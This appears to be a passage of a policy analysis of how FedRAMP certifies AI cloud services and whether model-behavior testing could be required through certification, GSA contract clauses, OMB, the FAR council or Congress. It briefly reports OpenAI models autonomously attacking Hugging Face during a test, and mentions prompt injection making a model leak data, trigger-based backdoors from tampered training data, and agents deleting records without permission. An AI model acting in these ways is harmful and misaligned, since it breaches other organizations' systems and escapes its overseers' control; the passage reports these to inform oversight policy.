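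Companies can also accept a condition on priority more easily than one on certification. In 2024, a company that did not qualify for priority could still go through the normal review. A developer that refused to submit its model for testing would likewise lose time and assistance but keep access to the federal market.

That also limits how much pressure such a condition can exert, because priority is worth only as much as the delay it saves. It was worth a lot in August 2025, when FedRAMP had set August 19 as the last day for ordinary submissions to the first pilot, and a company that won priority could use a path that was about to close to its competitors. The full 20x path is now open to any company with a suitable product, so unless a long queue builds up, many developers might decide that an early review is not worth weeks of model testing. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models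 have gone live for government use*, reported that OpenAI had added newer models to its certified service. A test carried out once, in return for priority, could therefore soon be out of date.

FedRAMP can publish conditions in a week, and they can be removed just as quickly. The 2024 framework was supposed to last at least two years, but it ended eight days after a new president took office.

### Does priority favor companies that already have federal customers?

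Both schemes rewarded existing demand. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) gave an applicant one point for each current agency customer, half a point for each indirect customer (a FedRAMP-authorized service that used the product), and a quarter point for each sign of potential demand. An applicant needed three points, including at least one from a current customer.

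This requirement was easier to meet than it sounds, because FedRAMP counted an agency as a current customer if it was merely willing to partner with the company. One such agency, two indirect customers and four potential ones added up to exactly three points. But if too many companies applied, FedRAMP would choose those with the most demand. That favored established suppliers, because FedRAMP capped the points for indirect customers and for potential demand at two each but set no cap for current customers. A newcomer with one agency willing to partner could score at most five, while a company already working with 20 agencies would score at least 20.

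The 2025 criteria were harder to meet because five large agencies had to want the product, or the CIO Council had to recommend it. The council's members are likely to recommend products they already know. Well-funded companies could also build demand through low prices. Perplexity offered its product to agencies for 25 cents over an 18-month term. According to Washington Technology's *GSA, Perplexity ink first direct-to-government OneGov deal* (2025), it had joined the 20x pilot and qualified for priority partly to get onto GSA's schedule quickly. A small company with a better product might not be able to afford a nearly free trial on that scale.

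The objection is weaker when the comparison is with large cloud companies. Neither OpenAI nor Perplexity had its own FedRAMP authorization when it received priority, and OpenAI had depended on Microsoft's. Gordon Bitko told FedScoop that under the old path, finding an interested agency could take months or even years, and the process could cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Priority helped these two companies sell directly to agencies, which probably gave agencies more choice. FedRAMP also had good reason to spend its reviewers' limited time on products that many agencies wanted.

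Still, both companies were well known before they applied. ChatGPT had already appeared at the Treasury Department, NASA and the National Institutes of Health, and Perplexity had a free version for individual federal users. The schemes helped companies new to FedRAMP but offered little to those with no previous presence in government.

A testing condition tied to the same criteria would mainly cover the most popular products. That is a sensible place to start if testers are scarce, because a flaw in a widely used model affects more agencies. But specialized tools such as Precis would get no priority and so would not be tested, even if a department relied on one to decide which objections to a rule its officials read.

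## What does a certification say about an AI model's behavior?

A FedRAMP certification is evidence that a company protects the data agencies give it. The Consolidated Rules for 2026 (CR26) do not require evidence that the company's AI model answers accurately or refuses dangerous requests, so a certification does not show that it does either. For example, OpenAI has changed the models in ChatGPT Enterprise since FedRAMP approved it at the Moderate level in April 2026.

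### The risks an assessor examines

An agency that gives ChatGPT to its whole staff risks both ordinary cloud security failures and failures that come from the model itself.

| What could go wrong | Does CR26 cover it? | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee can still log in | Yes | Indicators on accounts and login |
| A thief reads stored conversations | Yes | Indicator on encryption |
| An engineer changes the service without leaving a trace | Yes | Indicator on logging changes |
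| The company leaves a known software flaw unrepaired | Yes | Rules on vulnerabilities |
| One agency's conversations appear in another agency's account | Yes | Rule on documenting information flows, and definition of a vulnerability |
| Hidden instructions in a document make the model leak data | Probably | Definition of a vulnerability |
| The model invents a court case | No | |
| The model claims to have checked a source it never opened | No | |
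| The model helps a user plan an attack on another organization | No | |

The difference comes mostly from definitions. FedRAMP (2026) takes its definition of a vulnerability from federal law, which defines it as a feature of hardware, software or procedure that could help someone defeat the controls protecting a system against "an unauthorized effort" to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Hidden instructions that make ChatGPT send an employee's files to a stranger fit this definition well, but an invented court case does not, because nobody was trying to get past a control.

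The legal wording could perhaps cover a model that helps people attack other organizations, since it refers to "an information system" without specifying whose. But FedRAMP's examples are weaknesses in a service's protection, such as misconfigurations and weak credentials. Its definition of a "likely exploitable" vulnerability also refers to harm "within the cloud service offering."

A wrong answer from a model does not clearly damage the integrity of federal data as FedRAMP defines it. The definition covers material that an agency or its users "upload, store, or otherwise supply" to the service. A question typed into ChatGPT clearly qualifies. The model's answer does not clearly qualify until an employee saves it, and by then the employee has put the mistake into the record without any security breach.

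FedRAMP takes the unreliability of generative AI into account for one purpose. Its definitions bar companies from using a model's output as "deterministic telemetry," meaning the factual record of a system's state. OpenAI therefore could not use a chatbot's output as evidence of its encryption settings. No similar rule sets a standard for the chatbot's answers to federal employees.

FedRAMP expects assessors to check every rule that applies to a service, and CR26 adds hundreds of rules. But none of these rules calls for a test of the model, and FedRAMP's log of changes through November 16, 2026 lists no such rule either.

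### What belongs inside the assessment

A FedRAMP assessment covers only part of a company. The *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the company to include every "information resource" that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. These resources include staff and policies as well as software. "Likely" means "a reasonable degree of probability based on context," and the company determines what is in scope. Software that an agency installs and runs on its own machines, such as a mobile app, is generally outside FedRAMP.

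The rule does not mention model weights, training systems or safety filters, so whether it covers them depends on how the company and its assessor read its general wording.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. The copy used to answer federal employees' questions processes their data, so it almost certainly falls within the scope of a FedRAMP assessment. An assessor could then ask who can copy or replace the weights. The answer would reveal nothing about the model's behavior, because a truthful model and a deceptive one could have identical access controls.

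It is harder to decide whether training systems belong in the assessment. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) states that ChatGPT Enterprise does not use business customers' inputs or outputs to train its models. OpenAI's training computers should therefore not normally handle federal data, but they could still affect it. Someone who tampered with the training data might teach a model to leak information whenever it encounters a certain phrase. The company first decides whether this is likely enough to bring the training computers into scope, and it has an incentive to prefer a smaller assessment.

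Safety filters are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. Filters in the live service read federal data, so they should be inside the authorization boundary, which marks the parts of the system that FedRAMP covers. The assessor would check whether outsiders could read or alter what passes through a filter, but no rule sets how many dangerous requests the filter has to catch.

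When a service sends questions to a model that another company runs, FedRAMP requires the certified company to document how it uses the outside resource, why it needs it, and how it limits the potential effect on federal data. Since November 2, 2026, FedRAMP has listed these resources on each product's Marketplace page and separated those with their own certification from those without. The list shows agencies which outside services a product depends on, but it doesn't cover how well a model performs.

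The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that developers who sell models through other companies' approved clouds could serve the government without applying the full set of security controls to the environments where they build their models. It warned that lapses during development could compromise a model and lead it to give false or misleading answers, which could be serious if the military or intelligence analysts relied on them.

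This observation appeared in a footnote, before OpenAI had its own certification. A developer's own certification closes this gap only if it covers the developer's training systems. Even then, the controls would show only that nobody had stolen the model or tampered with it. A model can also pick up a habit of guessing or deceiving from training that went as its developers planned.

### The rules for changing a model

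AI companies replace their models every few months, much more often than assessors carry out full reviews. FedRAMP deals with this through its rules on significant changes, which are changes "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system."

On the older Rev5 path, companies asked their agency customers to approve significant changes, except the routine ones that FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* exempted. Now they mostly need only announce such changes. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, the version for the 20x pilot, traces this to the 2024 memorandum in which OMB wanted companies to be able to update their products without "advance Government approval." In *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), FedRAMP said it wanted to reduce the burden on agencies and give the government the latest capabilities "without undue delay."

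FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) contains the current rules for Classes B, C and D. It sorts changes into four types:

| Type of change | FedRAMP's AI example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | None | Nothing; FedRAMP discourages formal notices |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify FedRAMP and agency customers within 10 business days after finishing |
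| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, such as training on it | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, then again after finishing and after checking the result |
| Change of certification class | None | Get a new assessment |

The company chooses the category. Its notice must explain that choice, the reason for the change, and the effect on customers, and must include an analysis of the business or security impact. The company also keeps records of how it decided, which FedRAMP can ask to see.

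Even for a transformative change, FedRAMP only recommends that an outside assessor review the plan first, and only where a security decision needs human judgment. It can require advance approval of changes only as a condition of a formal corrective action plan or another agreement with the company.

How FedRAMP classifies a model swap depends mainly on where the federal data goes. If OpenAI added a model that was far better at hacking than the last one, the change would still count as adaptive under FedRAMP's example, as long as the new model ran inside the existing service.

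Some new models arguably belong in the heavier category. FedRAMP's tests for a transformative change include whether it "alters the service risk profile," and its definitions mention major capabilities that may change how customers use a service. A model that can work alone on a task for a day might qualify if the previous one could only answer questions. But a company has little reason to choose the category with a six-week wait if it can point to a specific example that supports using the lighter one.

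Smaller updates may need no notice. FedRAMP counts code that "applies normal fixes and improvements" as routine, and a company might treat a minor adjustment to a model the same way. That adjustment could still change how often the model refuses a request or answers "I don't know."

### GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT Enterprise

When ChatGPT Enterprise received its Moderate approval, its most powerful models included GPT-5.5. OpenAI said at the time that it would keep expanding the service through the change-notification process. It released the GPT-5.6 family publicly on July 9, and a spokesperson told Kelley that federal customers got the new models one day later under the existing certification. A source familiar with the matter said that certifications "apply to the cloud service offering."

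During one of OpenAI's tests, several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced of the new family, autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI identified its models as the source on July 21. By OpenAI's dates, federal customers already had access to the models before either company disclosed the attack, although Kelley described the models as reaching government weeks after it. The Department of Health and Human Services got several of the models for all its staff in late July, after Hugging Face's disclosure.

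OpenAI did not need anyone's approval to add the models if they ran within the service FedRAMP had already certified. ChatGPT's certification dates from the pilot, but the pilot rules contain the same example about adding models. Under either set of rules, OpenAI had to notify FedRAMP and its agency customers within ten business days of finishing the change, but did not need a new independent assessment.

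If OpenAI finished on July 10, its notice was due by July 24, three days after it had identified its models as the source of the attack. The notice had to summarize "any new risks identified." It is unclear whether an attack on another company would count, because the rule concerns the security of the certified service. A cautious company would probably mention it. The rules do not require companies to publish these notices, so outsiders cannot easily find out what OpenAI told its customers.

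CR26 might not have required a separate incident report either. Companies must report an incident to FedRAMP if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. As Davis Wright Tremaine noted, this appears narrower than the previous standard, which included a "potential" loss. Nextgov/FCW did not report that the attack affected any federal data. A certified company's model could therefore attack someone else's systems without the company having to file an incident report with FedRAMP.

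On July 23, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman said publicly that the attack had "unequivocally changed" cybersecurity and that companies unable to repair dangerous flaws quickly should stay out of the federal market. Under the rules Nextgov/FCW described, companies must begin reducing the risk from the most serious flaws within two or four days. Waterman's warning was about how well cloud companies could defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. He announced no new enforcement and set no conditions for offering the models themselves to agencies.

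The government had reviewed GPT-5.6 before its release, but through a different office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that OpenAI limited access to a small group of government-vetted partners during CAISI's review. The models' abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity had drawn officials' attention. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during the talks.

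CR26 does not require companies to include the results of a CAISI review in their certification packages, so an agency choosing between two certified chatbots might not learn from the packages that CAISI had examined only one of the models.

By September 10, OpenAI was also offering agencies GPT-6 Astra, and more than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT. If OpenAI added this model to its certified service in the same way, the service gained two new generations of models within five months of its Moderate approval.

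### NIST's planned controls for AI systems

NIST is developing AI security controls that could narrow part of the gap. They will be overlays, which adapt the general catalog of controls in SP 800-53 to a particular kind of system by selecting the relevant controls and adding guidance. The project, originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, is now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

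The plans include separate overlays for chatbots, predictive systems and AI agents. They also explicitly cover items that FedRAMP's scope rule leaves out, such as training data and model weights. If FedRAMP adopted the chatbot overlay, an assessor might have to check who could alter a model's training data, or how the company defends against instructions hidden in documents.

The overlays would probably do little about the last three rows of the first table. They are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so their idea of risk is much the same as CR26's. NIST also plans to draw on its draft guidance about the misuse of powerful models, which might lead to some controls on what a chatbot will help with, but a rule on how often a chatbot may invent facts would be a much bigger departure from that idea of risk.

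None of the overlays appears to be finished. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, such as fraud detectors. That overlay would not apply to ChatGPT. That month, the publications page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) listed only a guide to the types of attack on machine learning. On the renamed project's page, NIST still says it "will develop" the overlays.

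FedRAMP's own changes may also limit the overlays' effect. The overlays would fit easily into Rev5, which uses the SP 800-53 controls directly, but that path is closing to new applicants. On the 20x path, FedRAMP would have to link the new controls to its security indicators or write new indicators. A link alone would not necessarily make companies do anything differently, as with the 18 controls FedRAMP added to one indicator in October 2026.

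### The case for leaving model behavior to agencies

In FedRAMP's defense, Congress and OMB gave it the job of checking cloud security, not judging AI models. Its mistaken description of an AI benchmark in 2024 suggests that model testing was not one of its strengths.

The risk also depends on how an agency uses the product. A chatbot that sometimes invents a citation may be tolerable for drafting an office newsletter but unacceptable for deciding disability claims. FedRAMP's reviewers don't know which use an agency has in mind.

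OpenAI described the use of ChatGPT as "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions." FedRAMP expects the officials who authorize a service to account for the risk that the company will change it. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the CR26 rules for agencies, also requires them to tell FedRAMP about any concern serious enough that they might stop using a service.

This reply is largely right about reliability. The Department of Transportation is in the best position to test whether a chatbot can summarize comments on the department's regulations, and a general test score would be a poor substitute for that test.

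The reply is weaker for abilities that a model has wherever it runs. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol can carry out a cyberattack does not depend on which department bought it. If every agency tested for such abilities separately, they would duplicate work, which FedRAMP exists to prevent, and most would probably lack the specialists to test well. An agency might reasonably decide that the ability hardly matters for staff who only write memos, but it would first need to know about the ability.

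The change rules also make it harder for agencies to rely on their own tests. A department might spend a month checking ChatGPT's answers about its regulations, and OpenAI could then add a new model and notify the department up to ten business days later. By then, employees could have used the new model for two weeks, although the department had tested only the old one. The department could ask for OpenAI's test results, but making them a condition of using the service might conflict with FedRAMP's limit on extra information requests.

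## Who has the authority to add a model-testing condition?

Six parties could require AI developers to have their models tested before agencies use them: a single agency, FedRAMP, GSA as a buyer, OMB, the council that writes federal purchasing rules, and Congress. None appears to have required a completed test as a general condition of sale. GSA has come closest. Since October 2026, one of its contract clauses has let the government run its own tests on the language models it buys.

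| Who acts | Instrument | Who would have to comply | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | Terms in its own ATO or contract | That agency's suppliers | The next official drops the terms |
| FedRAMP | A change to its rules | Every certified cloud service | Another rule change |
| GSA | A clause in its own contracts | Companies that sell AI through GSA | GSA rescinds the clause |
| OMB | A memorandum | Executive agencies, and through them their suppliers | A new memorandum |
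| The acquisition council | A clause in the government-wide purchasing rules | Most federal contractors | New text from the council |
| Congress | A statute | Whomever Congress names | Another statute, or an expiry date |

### One agency's own terms

The Department of Transportation's authorizing official could refuse to sign an ATO for Precis until the company showed how often its summaries left out objections. This would not require a new regulation.

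The main obstacle is FedRAMP's rule against extra information requests, which an agency can override only if it finds a "demonstrable need." The department could argue that Congress told agencies to presume only that the security assessment is adequate, and that a test of summaries is not a security assessment. But FedRAMP's rule is broader than the statute, so the argument might fail.

The department would have more freedom when buying the product. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes two ways to use it. An agency can set a floor, which every bidder must meet to be eligible, or a discriminator, which gives bidders that meet it a better rating without excluding the others. Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behavior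 before anyone announces a mandate.

For example, the department could give extra credit to bidders that supplied independent test results. If competitors had such results, the maker of Precis would probably get some too. But the Environmental Protection Agency could ignore the results, and a large developer might reject a small agency's terms.

### FedRAMP's rules and the meaning of "security assessment"

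FedRAMP changes its rules through requests for comment. Anyone may respond, and FedRAMP (2026) promises to give an individual's comment the same consideration as a large company's. It released six proposals in January 2026, took comments for between 30 and 57 days, and published the finished rulebook in June. FedRAMP could probably publish a model-testing rule about half a year after proposing it, and could repeal the rule just as quickly.

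One of the six proposals would have made companies report what their independent assessments cost. FedRAMP said it needed this information to comply with the FedRAMP Authorization Act. It has no similar instruction for model tests, so it would have to rely on the Act's general wording, which lawyers could read in two ways.

On the narrow reading, Congress gave FedRAMP authority only over information security. The Congressional Record's *FedRAMP Authorization Act* (2022) describes a House version of the bill as "to improve the cybersecurity of the Federal Government." The Act lets the FedRAMP Board set requirements for security assessments. It also makes OMB responsible for encouraging consistent use of "secure cloud computing products and services," in the words of *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. Congress wrote a separate section to require a different kind of information, assessors'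 foreign interests, but wrote none on whether a product gives correct answers.

The broad reading relies on another part of the Act, where Congress told GSA to identify the criteria that make a cloud service eligible for FedRAMP approval. Congress did not list the criteria but required them to be consistent with OMB's guidance. If OMB decided that agencies could not judge an AI service without test results, GSA could arguably make those results a criterion.

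Supporters of this reading could also cite federal law's definition of information security, which includes protecting information from unauthorized use, modification and destruction. The definition does not require a human attacker. An AI agent that deletes an agency's records without permission has destroyed federal information, even if no one tricked it into doing so.

FedRAMP's authority therefore probably depends on the test. It could require a company to test whether hidden instructions make its model leak data, since even the narrow reading covers that. It would also have a good case for requiring tests of whether an agent stays within the permissions an agency gives it. Its case would be weaker for a test of whether the model can attack other organizations, because the Act is mainly about protecting federal information. Requiring a minimum score for factual accuracy or political neutrality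 would probably go beyond the Act.

FedRAMP could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to disclose test results without setting a pass mark. Agencies need information to decide whether to authorize a product, and supplying it is much of what FedRAMP does. A company that lost its certification over a low accuracy score would have a stronger case in court than one that only had to publish the score.

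### GSA's AI clause

GSA has a separate power as a buyer to change all the contracts on its Multiple Award Schedule at once, through what it calls a mass modification. Before one planned change, the law firm PilieroMazza told contractors in *GSA MAS Refresh 31* to be ready to accept the new terms within 60 days.

GSA used this process to propose an AI clause on March 6, 2026. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would let the government run its own benchmarks on the live AI system "at any time" and require the company to provide the tools. Before replacing a model, the company would have to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try the new one alongside the old, for 30 days if it is a major version. That would have given the Department of Transportation time to repeat its tests of ChatGPT before the old model became unavailable.

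The same draft would have barred an AI system from refusing requests on the basis of its developer's "discretionary policies." It would have given GSA the right to test a model's safety while forbidding some of the refusals that make a model safe.

Contractors objected, and GSA published a new draft on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA dropped the ban on refusals and extended the clause from schedule contracts to all the contracts it administers. GSA kept the right to test without warning.

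The June draft was stricter about "unbiased AI," a term from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. In March, GSA had asked companies to make "commercial efforts" to keep their systems truthful and free of ideological bias. In June it told them to "ensure" this, which no language model developer can be certain of doing. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had serious objections to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

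GSA announced the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared from it. Companies must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective when users ask for facts. The government kept the right to run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content," and anything else it chooses. It can also suspend use of a model at any time.

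Companies must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. This partly fills a gap in FedRAMP's rules, under which a company reports a new model mainly for its effect on security. If an agency bought ChatGPT Enterprise under a contract with this clause, OpenAI would have to report a new model that was noticeably worse at admitting uncertainty.

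The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is "a material feature," according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It would therefore cover Precis. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an approved departure from the usual purchasing rules for a whole group of contracts. The deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a permanent regulation after public comment. GSA planned to add the clause to the schedule contracts on November 6. For other existing contracts, the officer in charge decides whether to add it.

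The final clause shows that the government can attach conditions on a model's behavior to its contracts without a new law. But it is incomplete as a testing condition. It lets the government test a model but doesn't require anyone to do so before an agency starts using it, and it sets no pass mark. GSA can get help from CAISI. In March 2026 the two signed an agreement to support evaluations for USAi, a GSA platform where agencies try out AI products.

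### OMB and the acquisition council

OMB can act on FedRAMP directly, because GSA's criteria must follow OMB's guidance. It could amend its 2024 memorandum to say that an AI service's authorization package should include certain test results. This would strengthen FedRAMP's legal position, though OMB could not give the program powers that Congress had withheld.

OMB could also bypass FedRAMP and tell agencies what to require when they buy AI, as it did after Trump signed the "unbiased AI" order. OMB issued a memorandum on the order's principles, and agencies began writing them into contracts. According to Tillipman, the Department of Energy told its contracting officers to treat compliance as "material" to whether a company could win a contract and be paid. The department's clause also binds subcontractors at every level, so it can apply to a model developer that has never signed a federal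 contract.

The word "material" matters because of the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money from companies that make false statements to get paid. If Precis's maker certified that its product met the principles, and the model it licensed did not, the company could face a lawsuit, so it would want the same promise from the model's developer. A testing condition could pass from the agency to the software company to the developer in the same way.

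The acquisition council could add a model-testing condition for the whole government. It writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases. Permanent changes to the FAR normally require public notice and comment. During its current overhaul, however, the council has instead been publishing model text that agencies are supposed to adopt through their own class deviations within 30 days, according to the Department of Commerce's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025).

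The council has already introduced a clause, FAR 52.222-90, that requires contractors to supply reports and open their records to the government. In its instructions, GSA let contracting officers decide whether to add the clause to contracts due to expire by the end of 2026, which implies that they had to add it to contracts expiring later. A testing clause could apply to existing AI contracts in the same way. Unlike a FedRAMP rule, it could also cover models that agencies run on their own machines.

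Such a clause would face legal limits too. Contractors have already challenged the Trump administration's requirements on diversity programs in court, and those cases may help settle what the government can demand as a condition of doing business with it. A test of whether a product works as advertised would be easier to justify than a condition unrelated to the purchase. If one president's officials add the clause by deviation, the next administration can remove it.

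### Congress and the 2027 sunset

Congress could settle the question of authority by writing model testing into law. Its deadline for revisiting FedRAMP is December 23, 2027, when the Act repeals ten sections of the U.S. Code (3607 through 3616). In FedRAMP's copy of the Act, these include the sections on the Board, independent assessment, and the roles of GSA, OMB and the agencies.

FedRAMP could survive the repeal, since it ran on OMB policy alone before the Act, and FISMA would still require agencies to secure their systems. But agencies would no longer have to presume that FedRAMP's assessments are adequate, and could again demand any extra security evidence they wanted. The repeal would not clearly give FedRAMP power to test models for accuracy, because FISMA is also about information security.

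Congress may simply postpone the Act's expiration date. In December 2025 it let the authority lapse for GSA's Technology Modernization Fund, which pays to upgrade agencies' computer systems. Nextgov's *Funding bill extends TMF and cyber measures through September* (2026) reported that the fund could make no new investments for more than a month before lawmakers moved to revive it in a spending package. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that the House voted in September 2026 to extend several expiring cybersecurity laws until December 11 through another temporary spending bill. A similar extension for FedRAMP would keep the program running without changing the Act's wording.

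If Congress amends the Act, the simplest change would be to add a sentence stating that the assessment of an AI service may include tests of the model's behavior. Congress would then have to decide whether agencies should presume those tests adequate. A presumption would work badly for tests of accuracy, since agencies need different levels of accuracy for different uses. Congress could limit the presumption to tests of abilities that a model has wherever it runs, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack.

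### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026, giving the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model."

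The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be before its public release.

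Trump had called off the signing of an earlier draft in May. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* noted that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI."

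Under the order Trump signed, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. That list does not include buying a model. A later section preserves the powers agencies already have by law. An agency that refused to buy an untested model would be using its ordinary power to choose what it buys, and the developer could still release the model to everyone else.

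The order neither creates nor prevents a testing condition in federal purchasing. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could complete the process without anyone checking whether it invents court cases.

### Can purchasing turn a voluntary review into a requirement?

Tillipman argues that government model testing can become a condition of federal contracts without a new law. Most agencies cannot judge an advanced model's cyber capabilities themselves, so they will want to rely on a central assessment. Once some developers can say their models have been through the government's process, contracting officers will start to prefer those models, and may later require participation.

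Developers also have reason to accept a testing condition. Earlier in 2026, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the government led to an order for all agencies to stop using the company's technology. A court temporarily blocked the order, but other developers had seen that a dispute with the government could put their federal business at risk.

FedRAMP is one of three precedents Tillipman uses to support the argument. OMB's guidance became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and Congress later put the program into law. This shows that a central review can control access to the federal market long before Congress acts. But OMB told agencies to use FedRAMP from the start, whereas the June framework is voluntary for developers. FedRAMP also gave agencies a cheaper way to do something FISMA already required. There is no comparable general duty to test AI models,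 so a contracting officer who ignored the framework would usually save work.

The second precedent is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's program for checking that contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. It grew out of a 2010 executive order and eventually became a clause in defense contracts. The Pentagon suspended most of CMMC's planned rollout three weeks after Tillipman wrote, on June 23, 2026, that such frameworks "outlast the administrations that create them."

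Starting November 10, 2026, many contractors would have needed an assessment by an outside firm, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer suspended that step on July 13. In *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War then told contracting officers to remove the requirements from new and existing contracts. Contractors must still follow the security rules, but for now most assess themselves. By September, the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to its review of the program, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

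CMMC therefore supports only half of Tillipman's argument. An executive order did lead to a contract requirement, but that took about 15 years, and officials then suspended the outside assessments with a memorandum while keeping the security rules. If model testing followed the same course, developers might still have to test their models but lose the independent testers who could show whether they had done it well.

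Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, the third precedent, requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Companies had to document how their products complied, and other large customers began asking for the same documents. Many companies found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to keep a separate federal version. A testing condition could likewise spread to the private market, because developers would rather not maintain a tested model for the government and an untested one for banks.

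Section 508 was a law from the beginning, and Tillipman uses it to show what Congress could do. It offers little evidence about whether a voluntary program will become compulsory. Section 508's standards are also public, so a company can check its own product before bidding, whereas the June order's threshold for a covered model is classified.

The "unbiased AI" terms are better evidence than any of the three because they are recent and concern model outputs. They went from an executive order to clauses in federal contracts in little more than a year. But Trump had ordered agencies to adopt those principles, whereas he made the June framework voluntary. Even with that order, GSA weakened the wording from "ensure" to "reasonable efforts" when companies objected. Tillipman is probably right that purchasing could make model reviews compulsory, but someone with authority over agencies would have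 to want that.

The secrecy of the NSA's process also limits what a contract could require. Tillipman describes the "covered" label as a warning that a model is dangerous enough to need special handling, so an agency would be unlikely to require that a model be covered. It could ask whether the developer had offered its model for assessment, but it would not learn from the answer what the assessors found. Tillipman would have CAISI publish the testing methods and let accredited private firms run many of the tests, with the NSA contributing classified details about threats. FedRAMP already works in much the same way, with public rules and private assessors.

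## How could a testing condition be built into certification?

FedRAMP could make model testing a condition of priority, require companies to disclose which tests their models have undergone, or add testing to the requirements for certification. It could also rely on another office to approve the model. FedRAMP has not adopted any of these designs, so the table describes how each would probably work.

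| Design | What the company submits | Who checks it | What triggers a retest | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority condition | A test report, with its request for priority | FedRAMP's staff, mainly for completeness | Nothing, once FedRAMP has granted priority | The company waits in the ordinary queue |
| Disclosure | A list of tests and results, in the certification package | The accredited assessor, for accuracy | Nothing, but a new model needs a new entry | Agencies judge a poor result; a false entry puts the certification at risk |
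| Indicator or AI class | Regular test results from the live service | The accredited assessor and FedRAMP | The testing schedule or a new model | The company must fix the problem or eventually lose its certification |
| Model approval | The developer submits the model; the cloud company cites the approval | A testing office; the assessor confirms the version | A new version that differs enough from the last | Certified services cannot offer that model to agencies |

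### A condition on priority

The easiest change would be to add a sixth criterion to FedRAMP's 2025 list for prioritizing AI services. A company seeking priority would submit an outside tester's report on the model it planned to sell. FedRAMP's staff would confirm that the report was complete and covered that model, much as they planned in 2024 to do with model cards.

The company could replace the tested model the day after its certification. FedRAMP could extend the condition a little past that point, because it also promised to help priority companies encourage agencies to adopt their products, and it could withdraw that help from a company that switched to an untested model. But losing the help would matter little to a company whose product agencies already wanted.

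### Disclosure in the certification package

Certification could require the company behind Precis to list each model it uses and the tests that model has undergone. For each test, the company would give the tester, the date, the model version and the result, and state whether the safety filters were on. The assessor would compare these entries with the test reports. The company could keep a model with poor results in the service, but could lose its certification if it invented a test.

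Besides the package itself, FedRAMP has two places for this information. One is the quarterly report that companies must now produce. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it includes accepted vulnerabilities, incidents and transformative changes. A company that classed its new model as an adaptive change would not have to list it among the transformative changes, so FedRAMP would need to add an item for models.

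The notices about significant changes are a better place for test results. Companies must supply them in JSON as well as readable text and keep the past 12 months of notices available, so an agency could track a service's changes from one model to the next. FedRAMP also lets companies add any information they consider relevant. OpenAI could therefore include test results in its next notice without any change to the rules.

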